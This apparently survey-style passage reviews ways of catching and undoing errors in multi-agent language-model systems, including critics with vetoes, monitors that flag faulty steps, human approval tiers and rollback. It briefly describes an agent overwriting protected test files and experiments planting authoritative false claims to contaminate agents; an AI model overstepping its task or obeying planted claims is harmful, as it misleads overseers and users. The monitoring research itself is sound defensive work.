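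Kim, Gu and colleagues found something similar on web research. In centralised teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong orchestrator with models from all three developers. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers also did better than a team of strong models, scoring 42% compared with 32%. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed teams did worse than teams of strong models, so the Anthropic result may not carry over to other systems.

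This is compatible with the finding that errors do the most damage in the orchestrator. Strong workers can make up for a vague assignment by searching well, but a wrong fact in the assignment can still mislead all of them. A developer with a limited budget could therefore use strong models for the workers and spend a little more on checking the orchestrator's few decisions against the original sources.

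### Critics with the power to reject

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), who work at the software company Isotopes AI, give reviewers more authority. Their paper, *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describes a system of more than 50 specialised agents for analysing business data. A planner writes a plan and sets the criteria for an acceptable result in advance. The user approves the plan, other agents carry it out, and critics check the results. Writers and critics run on models from different developers.

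Each critic can reject work in its own area, such as code, charts or the final output, and other critics can't outvote it. After a rejection, the agents try again without changing the plan. If they keep failing, the system prompts the user for a new plan.

To see the effect of a veto, suppose an agent's work is wrong 20% of the time. Each checker approves 90% of correct work and 30% of wrong work, the checkers' mistakes are independent, and the agent makes a fresh attempt after each rejection.

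| Approval rule | Accepted work that is wrong | Sound work rejected | Model calls per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 7.7% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Two of three checkers | 5.3% | 2.8% | 4.9 |
| All three checkers | 0.9% | 27% | 6.8 |

Giving each of the three critics a veto blocks most bad work, but it also rejects more than a quarter of sound work. A majority rule rejects less sound work but lets through almost six times as much bad work. These differences would be smaller if the critics tended to make the same mistakes. A veto therefore makes most sense when a bad result would do serious harm, trying again is easy, and the critics look for different problems.

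Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that their system intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%, across 522 sessions in commercial use. Any interception rate is hard to measure because some errors go unnoticed. If critics stop 90 errors and users report another 10, the rate appears to be 90%, but it is really 69% if users missed 30 more. Counting rejected drafts instead of separate errors would raise the figure further, because one error can cause several rejections.

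In their detailed example, review is easy because the errors are visible and the agents can correct them by trying again. The system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers with a company's expense records. A critic noticed that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers for one supplier, dates for another and total amounts for the third. The agents fixed these problems in four, two and two attempts, respectively. They then matched eight of the nine invoices and correctly identified the ninth as awaiting payment.

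A fixed program could also have found the empty fields. A wrong price in the right field is harder to catch, particularly in this system, where agents see only summaries and samples of the data. The managers above receive only the approved result, not the failed attempts. This keeps their context short, but a result that took four attempts might need a closer check.

### More review for riskier tasks

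Some tasks don't need every critic. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a business system that chooses lighter or fuller review based on a task's risk, and can change the level during a run. In commercial use, more than 54% of tasks got the lightest review and 14.9% got the fullest. The system moved 8.2% to a higher level after work had begun.

When the researchers gave every task the fullest review, costs rose by 139% and the success rate fell by 3.7%. As in the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, more checking didn't produce more finished work. Reviewers may have rejected sound work, or the extra steps may have created more chances for something to go wrong.

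Removing individual reviewers also hurt performance. Without the critic, which looks for problems such as missing confirmations and actions beyond the agent's assignment, the relevant error rate rose from 0.5% to 6.3%. Without the verifier, which checks whether work is complete, 15.1% of the tasks that workers marked complete were unfinished, and the success rate fell by 7.2 points. The two reviewers have different jobs, so one could not simply replace the other.

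The weak point is the initial judgement of risk. A purchase of light bulbs would probably look routine and get the lightest review. A developer can reduce this problem by fully reviewing a random sample of the tasks judged low-risk, which also shows how many errors the light review misses.

### Letting workers question their instructions

Most of these arrangements send work up to a reviewer and corrections back down, which leaves little protection against errors in the orchestrator's own instructions. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a false notice given to a central manager reached every agent, so the workers weren't a reliable check on it.

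A critic with a veto doesn't solve this problem if it takes its standards from the plan. If the planner's limit of €40 per bulb became the test of success, the critic would approve the €3 supplier, just as the planner would. If the critic rejected the result for another reason, the workers would try again under the same mistaken plan. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe a system with one critic for plans and another that compares results with what the user wanted, but both would still need to see the supplier's page.

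Some evidence suggests that letting agents challenge each other helps. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which researchers introduced mistakes into some agents' responses. A hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. The researchers then tried letting agents challenge each other's output and adding a separate inspector, and reported recovering up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. That figure is a best case with planted mistakes, and it doesn't show how often a worker would challenge a wrong instruction from its own orchestrator.

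In the medical system, a single agent in a lower tier can ask for escalation even if its colleagues see no problem, and this feature could work for instructions too. But the next tier can refuse the case, and the final agent is told that higher tiers often have more context or expertise. That is a reasonable default in medicine, but in the purchasing system the first researcher knows more about the market price than the planner does.

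Questioning a doubtful instruction also disrupts work much less than vetoing it. If 5 of 100 instructions are wrong, and workers question three of those and 10% of the sound ones, the orchestrator gets 12 or 13 questions, only three of which point to a mistake. That would be poor precision for a critic that stops the work each time, but answering about ten unnecessary questions may take very little effort.

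The orchestrator has to get the answer from outside its notes, because rereading the planner's note would only confirm the €40. A useful rule would require the orchestrator to send the source with its answer, so that the researcher could read the words "box of 20" directly.

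## When should the review happen, and how often?

A company could check its planner's note before anyone uses it, check the work every few steps, run a reviewer in the background, or audit the purchase afterwards. A later review usually has more evidence but can prevent less.

| Timing | What it can still prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action takes effect | The action itself, such as sending the order | The agents wait for every check |
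| At intervals | Later work that would build on the error | Everything since the last check may be wasted, and some actions may already have had effects |
| Alongside the work | Most of the later work, if the reviewer is quick | The agents may have to discard what they did during the check |
| After the run | Use of a result that nobody has acted on yet, and the same mistake in future runs | The whole run may be wasted |

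If nobody can undo an action, only a check beforehand is safe. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions by risk and reversibility. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for a person's approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. Approval requests also need a time limit, after which they go to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Under this scheme, the light bulb order might need approval but the planner's note would not, so whoever approves the order should also check the price list.

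Stopping early can also save money. Maat, the rule-based handover checker, cut model costs by 17% to 53% in four of the six workflows that Elina tested, because later agents had less work to do. These figures cover only runs that finished or stopped for a real defect.

### A review every ten steps

In the earlier example, an agent with a 2% error rate per step had a 36% chance of getting all 50 steps right. Suppose a reviewer reads each block of ten steps when it is finished and catches 70% of the blocks that contain an error, and the agent then redoes each flagged block perfectly.

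A block is right the first time with probability 0.98^10, or 81.7%. The reviewer catches 70% of the other 18.3%, which adds 12.8 percentage points. Each block therefore ends up right 94.5% of the time, and the chance that all five are right is 0.945^5, or about 75%.

If the reviewer also flags 20% of sound blocks, the agent redoes about 0.8 sound blocks per run (5 × 0.817 × 0.2). It also redoes about 0.64 faulty ones, so more than half of the blocks it redoes were already sound.

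Most of the benefit depends on the assumption that a redo never repeats the error. If the redo repeats it half the time, the success rate drops from 75% to 53%. If the redo always repeats it, as it would if the planner's wrong note were left in place, the success rate falls to 36%, the same as with no reviews.

A perfect redo also makes infrequent reviews look too good. With a single review at the end, success would be 81%, but only because the agent would get all 50 steps right on its second try. It is more realistic to give every redo the same 2% risk per step and have the reviewer check each new attempt until one passes. With the same 70% recall and 20% false-alarm rate, the results are:

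| Review after every | Success | Average steps worked | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 60% | 104 | 2 |
| 25 steps | 64% | 83 | 3 |
| 10 steps | 67% | 71 | 7 |
| 5 steps | 68% | 66 | 13 |
| 1 step | 68% | 63 | 63 |

Reviewing every step instead of every ten takes nine times as many reviews and raises success by only one or two points. The table assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on blocks of any length, which is unlikely because a bad decision can look fine on its own.

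### Choosing the interval

The best interval depends on how much a check costs. Suppose a check never makes mistakes and costs as much as v steps of work, and the agent redoes a block of k steps until it passes. If q is the chance of getting a step right, the average cost per finished step is

(k + v) / (k × q^k)

This is lowest when

k = [√(v² + 4v/λ) − v] / 2, where λ = −ln(q)

With a 2% error rate per step and a check that takes as much work as one step, the best interval between checks is about 7 steps. It rises to about 13 steps if the check takes as much work as five steps, and to about 14 if the check still takes the work of one step but the error rate falls to 0.5%. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval k is close to √(v/λ), where v is the work per check, measured in steps, and λ is the error rate per step. Cutting the error rate to a quarter therefore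 roughly doubles the interval.

Engineers use a similar square-root rule to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a formula of this type for language-model agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. Their forecasts, fixed before the final tests, identified the best interval at every price of checking they tried. They also used the forecasts to choose between checking policies, but in that test a program checked each segment, so the result may not carry over to a reviewer that misses errors.

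The checks can be unevenly spaced. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a scheduler for human checks that works backwards from the end of a plan to find the best next checkpoint from each step. In its example, the checks come at the second, third and fifth states.

Another option is to review an agent's decisions when a specific event occurs. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) had a small model do the work while two even smaller monitors read its recent reasoning and actions. When the first monitor detected that the agent was stuck, a stronger model took over. When the second detected a completed milestone, the stronger model compared the screen with the task and with the last milestone it had approved. This worked better and cost less than checking at fixed intervals. It cut costs by up to 74.6% compared with using the stronger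 model throughout, with similar success, but much of that saving comes from giving routine steps to the cheaper model.

How the reviewer checks can matter more than how often. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), agents completed 46.1% of tasks on the VisualWebArena benchmark when a reviewer checked only at the end, and 46.9% when it checked every five steps. When the reviewer first described what success should look like and then judged the run, the figures rose to 54.0% and 54.9%. On a second benchmark, OSWorld, changing the timing or the method had small effects. The best combination scored 26.5% and the worst 23.4%.

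### AgentForesight: continue or raise an alarm

A reviewer that checks every step needs a very low false-alarm rate, because it has many chances to interrupt sound work. At a rate of 1% per step, it would interrupt about 39% of 50-step runs that contain no errors.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to review a run while it is in progress. After each step, the model reads the run so far and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. Unlike a reviewer that audits a finished run, it can't use later events to judge a step.

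The researchers collected about 2,300 runs on mathematics, coding and general tasks such as web research. They kept a successful run only if its answer matched the reference, all its tool calls were valid, and a language model judged every step consistent with its goal. They created some failed runs by planting an error in a successful run and letting the agents continue. For failures that occurred naturally, language models proposed the decisive step, and a majority of further checks had to confirm it.

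Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw pairs of unfinished runs that were identical except that one included the decisive error as its last step. It learned to raise an alarm when the error was present and continue when it wasn't. In the second, it earned a higher reward for raising the alarm closer to the right step and for naming the right agent. The first stage alone raised its F1 score for naming the exact step from 21% to 36%, the second alone to 50%, and both together to 66%.

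| On runs held back from training | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for the exact step | 66.4% | 46.6% |
| Exact step named in failed runs | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Average distance from the right step | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |
| Sound runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |

The two models are fairly close at naming the exact step, so AgentForesight-7B's main advantage is that it rarely interrupts sound runs. However, the 2.4% was measured on runs that had passed the same strict filter as the training data. Ordinary successful runs contain small mistakes that agents later correct, and these could trigger more alarms. The model's F1 score was also lower on general tasks (48.7%) than in mathematics (77.4%).

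Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested AgentForesight-7B on the Who&When collection, where it named the exact step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't all come from the same number of runs. They fit 15 of 26 for AgentForesight-7B and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1, so each model's score probably covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, AgentForesight-7B was right more often when it raised an alarm, but it didn't locate more errors. The collection contains only failed runs, so it can't provide a second estimate of the false-alarm rate.

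An alarm can also point to a step that has already passed, so scores for the named step don't fully measure how much time is left to intervene. In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich at step 3 when the answer was Bolton. AgentForesight-7B identified the right agent but placed the error at step 5.

Sometimes there is nothing to detect early on. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the turns in failed conversations and agent runs were highly relevant to the outcome, and that these often came late. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes another monitor for unfinished runs, gives an example of two runs that start identically and end differently. No monitor could distinguish them by their shared opening. The light bulb error is easier to detect early because the price list contradicts the note as soon as the planner writes it.

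### Checking small pieces before using them

*Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes SeqCV, a system that checks passages that can be much shorter than an agent's full answer. After an agent writes a short passage, SeqCV keeps it only if several different language models consistently support its content. Otherwise, SeqCV discards the passage and splits the subtask into smaller ones, each of which builds on all the answers that have already passed.

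Yao and colleagues report that SeqCV, which works through subtasks in order, gets more useful work done than systems that run them in parallel, because it doesn't have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. Across several tasks, its largest accuracy gain over existing systems was 30%.

Like other reviewers that share the same text, the models could still all accept "€40 per unit" if none of them opened the price list.

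### Reviews that run alongside the work

In *Sherlock*, a system by Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), the agents keep working while a reviewer checks their earlier output. If the reviewer's corrected version differs too much from the original, the system returns to the last verified output. Continuing to work during checks cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each one.

It makes sense for agents to keep working while a check runs, because most checks change little. In coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, the checked output commonly matched the original more than 60% to 80% of the time. If 80% of outputs pass, the agents avoid a wait four times out of five and discard some work the fifth time. But they must not send an order or an email until the check is finished.

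A single check could cost up to 53 times as much as producing the output, so Ro and colleagues also studied which steps to check first. They planted faults in more than 100 workflows and measured the effect on the final result. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later agents often repaired faults in the middle, though steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until it reaches its budget. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.3% compared with no checks.

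*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also runs its checks in the background. When the monitor finds a problem, the agent restarts the step with a record of what went wrong, and the system alters the prompt to encourage a different line of reasoning, which is meant to keep the agent from repeating the error. The agent also assesses the monitor's criticism instead of automatically accepting it, which should reduce the risk of switching back and forth between two answers.

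| Working model | Monitor | Average score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 63.6% |

Using a different model as the monitor helped a lot when Llama did the work but hardly at all when Qwen did. Qwen is the stronger model on these benchmarks, so Llama may have benefited more from Qwen's skill as a monitor than from its being a different model. Part of the gain came from undoing harm that the workflow had caused. On difficult arithmetic, Qwen scored 68.1% alone, 64.0% in the workflow and 69.9% with the Llama monitor.

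Liang and colleagues argue that background monitoring adds only a fixed overhead, regardless of the workflow's length. In their timing test on the arithmetic problems, the average time rose from 15.6 to 22.7 seconds with Qwen as the monitor, but fell to 15.0 seconds with Llama. Running a review in the background can keep the review itself from slowing the workflow, but redoing rejected work still causes delays.

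### When late corrections overshoot

A late correction has more contaminated work to deal with, as Xie and colleagues found, and it may also respond to an error that has since changed. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies this with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the error in an agent's estimate changes each round according to

e(t+1) = e(t) − β × e(t−δ)

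where:

- e(t) is the error in round t.
- β is the strength of the correction.
- δ is the delay in rounds.

Suppose an estimate of a shipping bill is €100 too high and β is 0.8. With no delay, the error shrinks to €20, then €4, then €0.80. With a delay of two rounds, the reviewer keeps correcting the old €100 error after the agent has lowered its estimate. The error goes from €100 to €20, −€60, −€140 and −€156, and later rises to €215.

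The estimate settles only if

β < 2 × sin(π / (4δ + 2))

| Delay in rounds | β must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

A slow reviewer should therefore correct more gently. For delays of two rounds or more, the limit is somewhat higher if the agents also move towards accurate neighbours without delay. If messages between agents are as late as the corrections, the same limit applies to the sum of the two influences.

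Itkin also asks where to put a limited number of correctors, which are agents with access to verified evidence. Itkin recommends placing them one at a time, each where it would most reduce the agents' combined sensitivity to random disturbances. This method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In a network of three closely linked groups of five agents, placing eight correctors this way lowered the sensitivity from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement lowered it to 2.5 on average, and choosing the agents with the most links lowered it to 2.9. The guarantee does not cover the average error from a constant fault, such as a planner that keeps repeating the wrong price, and Itkin has not tested the method on language models.

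The evidence that real agents swing this way is limited. Itkin had six models estimate numbers while a program calculated a correction, which the prompt told the models to follow. With β at 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, the estimates swung to both sides of the true value in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Without a delay, they did so in 0% to 4%. The experiment shows that agents can pass on a badly timed correction, but the program imposed the rule that causes the swings.

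A separate experiment with 400 factual questions could not establish whether delay made errors more or less variable, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. The first version of the paper was titled *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, and Itkin has since narrowed its claims. The model is most relevant to quantities such as budgets and forecasts, which can be too high or too low. Overshooting is not a risk when a reviewer simply replaces "€40 per unit" with the figure on the price list.

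### A vote on every one of a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of frequent checking. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves.

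MAKER gave each move to a fresh agent that saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Several agents proposed the next move and the resulting position, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance of getting all s steps right with a required lead of k votes is

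[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If agents err on 0.2% of moves, the chance of a perfect run is practically zero without voting. The chance rises to about 1.5% if the chosen move must lead by two votes, and to 99% if it must lead by three. A lead of three takes about three votes per move, or a little over 3 million in total. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

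Dividing the task into larger pieces makes voting more expensive, because two long answers rarely match exactly. If the error rate is 1% per move and the required vote lead stays the same, giving each agent 100 moves instead of one multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and giving it 500 multiplies the cost by about 150.

The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the agent was more likely to be wrong. Discarding them helped most on moves where several agents made mistakes together, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly cheap model that doesn't reason before answering. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

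The puzzle suits this method unusually well because each move has one right answer under the given strategy, the agents can see everything they need, and the system can compare their answers exactly. A short ordinary program could also solve it. Office tasks are usually harder to divide and rarely have a single right answer. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents vote on how to split a task, with promising early results in multiplying large numbers.

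The researchers also supplied a correct strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. If the strategy had been wrong, the agents could have followed it perfectly for a million moves without solving the puzzle.

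## What has to follow once a mistake is found?

Suppose the checker in the purchasing system flags the €24,000 comparison because it looks far too high for 600 light bulbs. The planner writes a new plan and asks the first researcher for quotes from three more firms. The researcher's note still contains "€40 per unit", so every new quote looks like a bargain, and the company again leaves its cheaper supplier. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the failed runs they examined, where no response fully removed the contaminated state.

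In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, at each step a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repairs, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also brings a 25% chance of removing the error, about 64% survive. If a reviewer flags the error at 25% of steps but only one flag in ten leads to its removal, about 22% survive. The rates are invented, but they show why a reviewer's recall alone is a poor guide to how much it helps: the benefit also depends on how often flagged errors are removed.

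### Five kinds of response

Wang and colleagues distinguish five responses to a problem, which have different effects on the light bulb purchase.

| Response | What it involves | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying | Repeating the step that failed | The writer compares the same two prices again |
| Replanning | Choosing different next steps | The planner asks for more quotes below €40 per bulb |
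| Rollback | Returning to a state from before the error | The planner reads the price list again, without its old note |
| Compensation | Taking a new action to offset an earlier one | The company cancels the order and pays any fee |
| Escalation | Handing the decision to a person | A buyer compares the recommendation with the price list |

Retrying suits a chance failure, such as a web page that didn't load, and replanning suits a dead end. Neither removes the wrong note. Rollback removes it, but the planner may misread the list again unless it also learns what went wrong.

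Retrying can cause harm if the first attempt worked. An agent might send an order that the supplier accepts, lose the confirmation to a network fault, and order again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation in 12 business workflows with two small open-weight models. Simple retrying duplicated an outside effect, such as a payment, in 53% of trials.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. Adding keys lowered the rate of duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services could use them. Those three had no duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent built on a language model may word its second request differently, and a key calculated from the wording would then no longer match. It is safer for the agent to ask the supplier whether the order exists before sending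 it again.

A person who takes over can also miss mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but ran generic checks, so they missed defects that produced no error message. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the person the proposed action, the checks already made, the remaining doubts and the decision they need to make. In the light bulb case, the buyer would also need the supplier's price list, since the recommendation looks fine without it.

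### Rolling back the agent and its workspace

An agent's work exists both in its context and in the files it has changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the context and files each time the agent makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier save point and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the old context and files, then adds the note.

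The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, and also removed one part of the system at a time.

| What the agent could do when stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from where it was | 62.2% |
| Restore context and files, and keep a note | 87.8% |
| Restore files and keep a note, but not restore context | 65.9% |
| Restore context and files, without a note | 51.2% |
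| Restore context and keep a note, but not restore files | 43.9% |

Restoring the agent's context without its files was worse than having no rollback. The context then describes an earlier workspace, while the files still contain later changes. Leaving out the note also made results worse, probably because the agent repeated its mistake.

In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and keep six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a script with the wrong setting, which overwrote them. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the script, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met every requirement.

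Unlike the purchasing system, these agents had an automatic checker that identified the first unmet requirement after each submission. The results therefore show what rollback adds when detection is reliable. In a test that started from 50 runs that were already stuck, AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that simply continued.

A rollback also has to go back the right distance and keep the right information. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses the latest save point at which the cause of the failure is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible. The system keeps lessons about the environment but drops claims about task progress, since the rollback has made those false. In the purchasing system, the rollback should return to a point before the planner's note, keep the fact that bulbs come in boxes of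 20, and drop the claim that a shortlist is ready. The method raised average success by up to 6.6 percentage points.

Measurements like these are new. The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored state had gone wrong, or what resources it took.

### Checking claims before they reach the next agent

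Rollback deals with an error after agents have used it. Xie and colleagues' message-checking layer tries to stop errors earlier by intercepting every message between agents. It records each claim, its source, and which other claims it supports or contradicts. It treats a new claim as untrusted until the record or outside evidence confirms it.

Suppose the planner sends the first researcher this order: "We need 600 bulbs within two weeks. The current supplier charges €40 per unit. Find a cheaper one." The user's request is already recorded as confirmed.

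In the first stage, the layer splits the message into claims that it can check separately and compares each with the confirmed claims. It marks a claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow otherwise. The quantity and the deadline are green because they match the user's request. The price is yellow because nothing in the record confirms or contradicts it.

In stage 2, the layer decides what to check. It has three settings for yellow claims. Speed, the fastest, passes them on tagged as uncertain. Balanced checks those from influential agents, such as agents that make decisions or combine results, and Strict checks them all. The planner is influential, so both Balanced and Strict would check the price. Under Speed, the researcher would get the €40 price with a warning.

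In stage 3, the layer searches for outside evidence and has a language model judge the claim. If the layer can open the price list, it should find that €40 is the price of a box of 20 and mark the claim red. If it can't, the claim stays yellow and the layer passes it on with a tag. The worst outcome is a careless check that confirms the claim because "€40" appears on the list. The wrong price would then count as trusted, and the layer could block an agent that later reported the correct €2.

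In stage 4, the layer either releases the message or returns it to the planner. If even one claim is red, the layer returns the whole message with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. The planner changes the price to €2 per bulb, and the researcher then looks for something cheaper. If the planner keeps failing to fix the message, the layer eventually removes the red claims and sends the rest.

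Xie and colleagues call this last stage rollback, but it only returns a message and doesn't undo anything an agent has done. The planner would still have to correct the shared notes, because the writer gets its prices from them.

The first stage has to be cautious because a false claim it marks green gets no further check. In a test on claims labelled by people, the small language model that does the comparing wrongly marked 2.3% of unsupported claims green, while GPT-4o-mini did so for 20.5%. These percentages fit a set of only 52 claims, 44 of them unsupported. The small model seems to have recognised just four of the eight supported claims, so its caution leaves more work for the later stages.

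### How well the layer worked

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in systems built with three frameworks, on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. They planted one false claim in each run. They measured infection control, the share of runs whose final result was free of the claim, and safe completion, which also requires the result to be usable. They compared the layer with self-review, in which each agent checked its own message before sending it, and with two other ways of blocking errors.

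| Method | Infection control | Safe completion | Tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 0.32 | 0.32 | 12,749 |
| Layer, Speed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21,227 |
| Layer, Balanced | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30,844 |
| Layer, Strict | 0.94 | 0.93 | 57,610 |
| Blocking whole messages | 0.79 | 0.11 | 19,902 |
| Blocking unexpected handovers | 0.76 | 0.16 | 13,323 |

The last two methods kept the false claim out of most final results but usually left no usable result. The layer avoids this by requesting a correction to the claim and letting the work continue.

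Speed provides most of the improvement in safe completion. Strict raises it by another five percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens. Self-review uses the fewest tokens in the last column, which covers only runs that ended well. If failed runs used as many tokens as successful ones, each usable result would take about 40,000 tokens with self-review and 24,000 with Speed.

In two-thirds of the runs, the researchers worded the planted claim to sound authoritative, which made it quite unlike an honest mistake. There, infection control averaged about 6% for self-review and between 86% and 93% for the layer's three settings. In the other third, they stated the claim plainly. About 79% of MetaGPT runs and nearly all AutoGen runs then ended clean without any defense, compared with 82.5% and 100% with self-review. Self-review's high scores on plainly stated claims therefore show little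 about whether it works.

Unlike the other methods, the layer also had a knowledge base to check claims against. Some of its advantage probably comes from that evidence rather than from the four stages. A company would need its own knowledge base with current price lists.

To see which parts of the layer mattered, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time from the Strict version.

| Version | Infection control | Tokens used |
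|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |
| Without blocking and rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |

Without blocking and rollback, the layer could still check claims, but this made almost no difference to the result because the false claims still reached the next agent. It also used almost five times as many tokens as a system with no defence. The version that didn't split messages did best of the three, but its results varied widely between runs.

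### SagaLLM and compensating actions

Once an agent has placed an order or booked a flight, correcting a message is not enough. Database engineers faced a similar problem with long transactions, which are groups of operations that should either all take effect or leave no trace. This is hard to guarantee when the operations take days or involve several companies. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which breaks a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with a compensating action. If the fourth short transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first, in that order.

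Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this idea to language-model agents. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. It needs a flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. Each booking goes through the same steps:

1. A separate validation agent checks the details and confirms that any earlier booking it depends on has succeeded.
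2. A worker makes the booking.
3. The validator checks the result, including whether the trip is still within budget.
4. If the booking passes, the system commits it to its records, and a coordinator records how to cancel it.

The validator is separate because Chang and Geng don't trust language models to check their own work. It can see every agent's output and the full transaction history. Its second check comes after the worker has made the booking, so if it fails, the booking has to be cancelled.

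Suppose the hotel booking in Cologne fails. The coordinator works out which other bookings depend on it and cancels those in reverse order. The validator confirms that the remaining bookings fit together, and the agents replan only the affected part of the trip, so the flight to Berlin might stay unchanged. The purchasing system could use the same kind of record to determine that a wrong price affects the shortlist and the recommendation but not the delivery times.

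Language models also write the compensating actions, which programmers used to write by hand for each application. This saves work, but a mistake in a cancellation procedure may go unnoticed until someone needs the procedure. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng) validates these procedures in advance but leaves formal proofs of their correctness to future work. *POLAR* (2026) criticises SagaLLM and a similar system because people can audit their rollback only after it has run. It proposes working out the recovery steps before an action, so that whoever approves the action can inspect them too.

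The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng tested four models on four planning problems in March 2025, but they report no success rates. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding when, at 1:00 pm, an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM is designed to prevent this by keeping a log of completed actions that a new plan can't alter. OpenAI's o1 found a workable plan without SagaLLM. The cases show a weakness in replanning, but they don't test how often an agent can cancel a real booking.

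### Effects that nobody can undo

A system can always restore an agent's beliefs by deleting text from its context. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with the outside world, where the options for repair depend on what the agent has done.

| Kind of action | Example | What the system can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opening a price list | Nothing needs undoing |
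| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete the file |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it and pay a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data, or making a payment that has settled | Nothing that restores the earlier state |

A better model or planner doesn't change what can be done after an action has been taken. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tools instead, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

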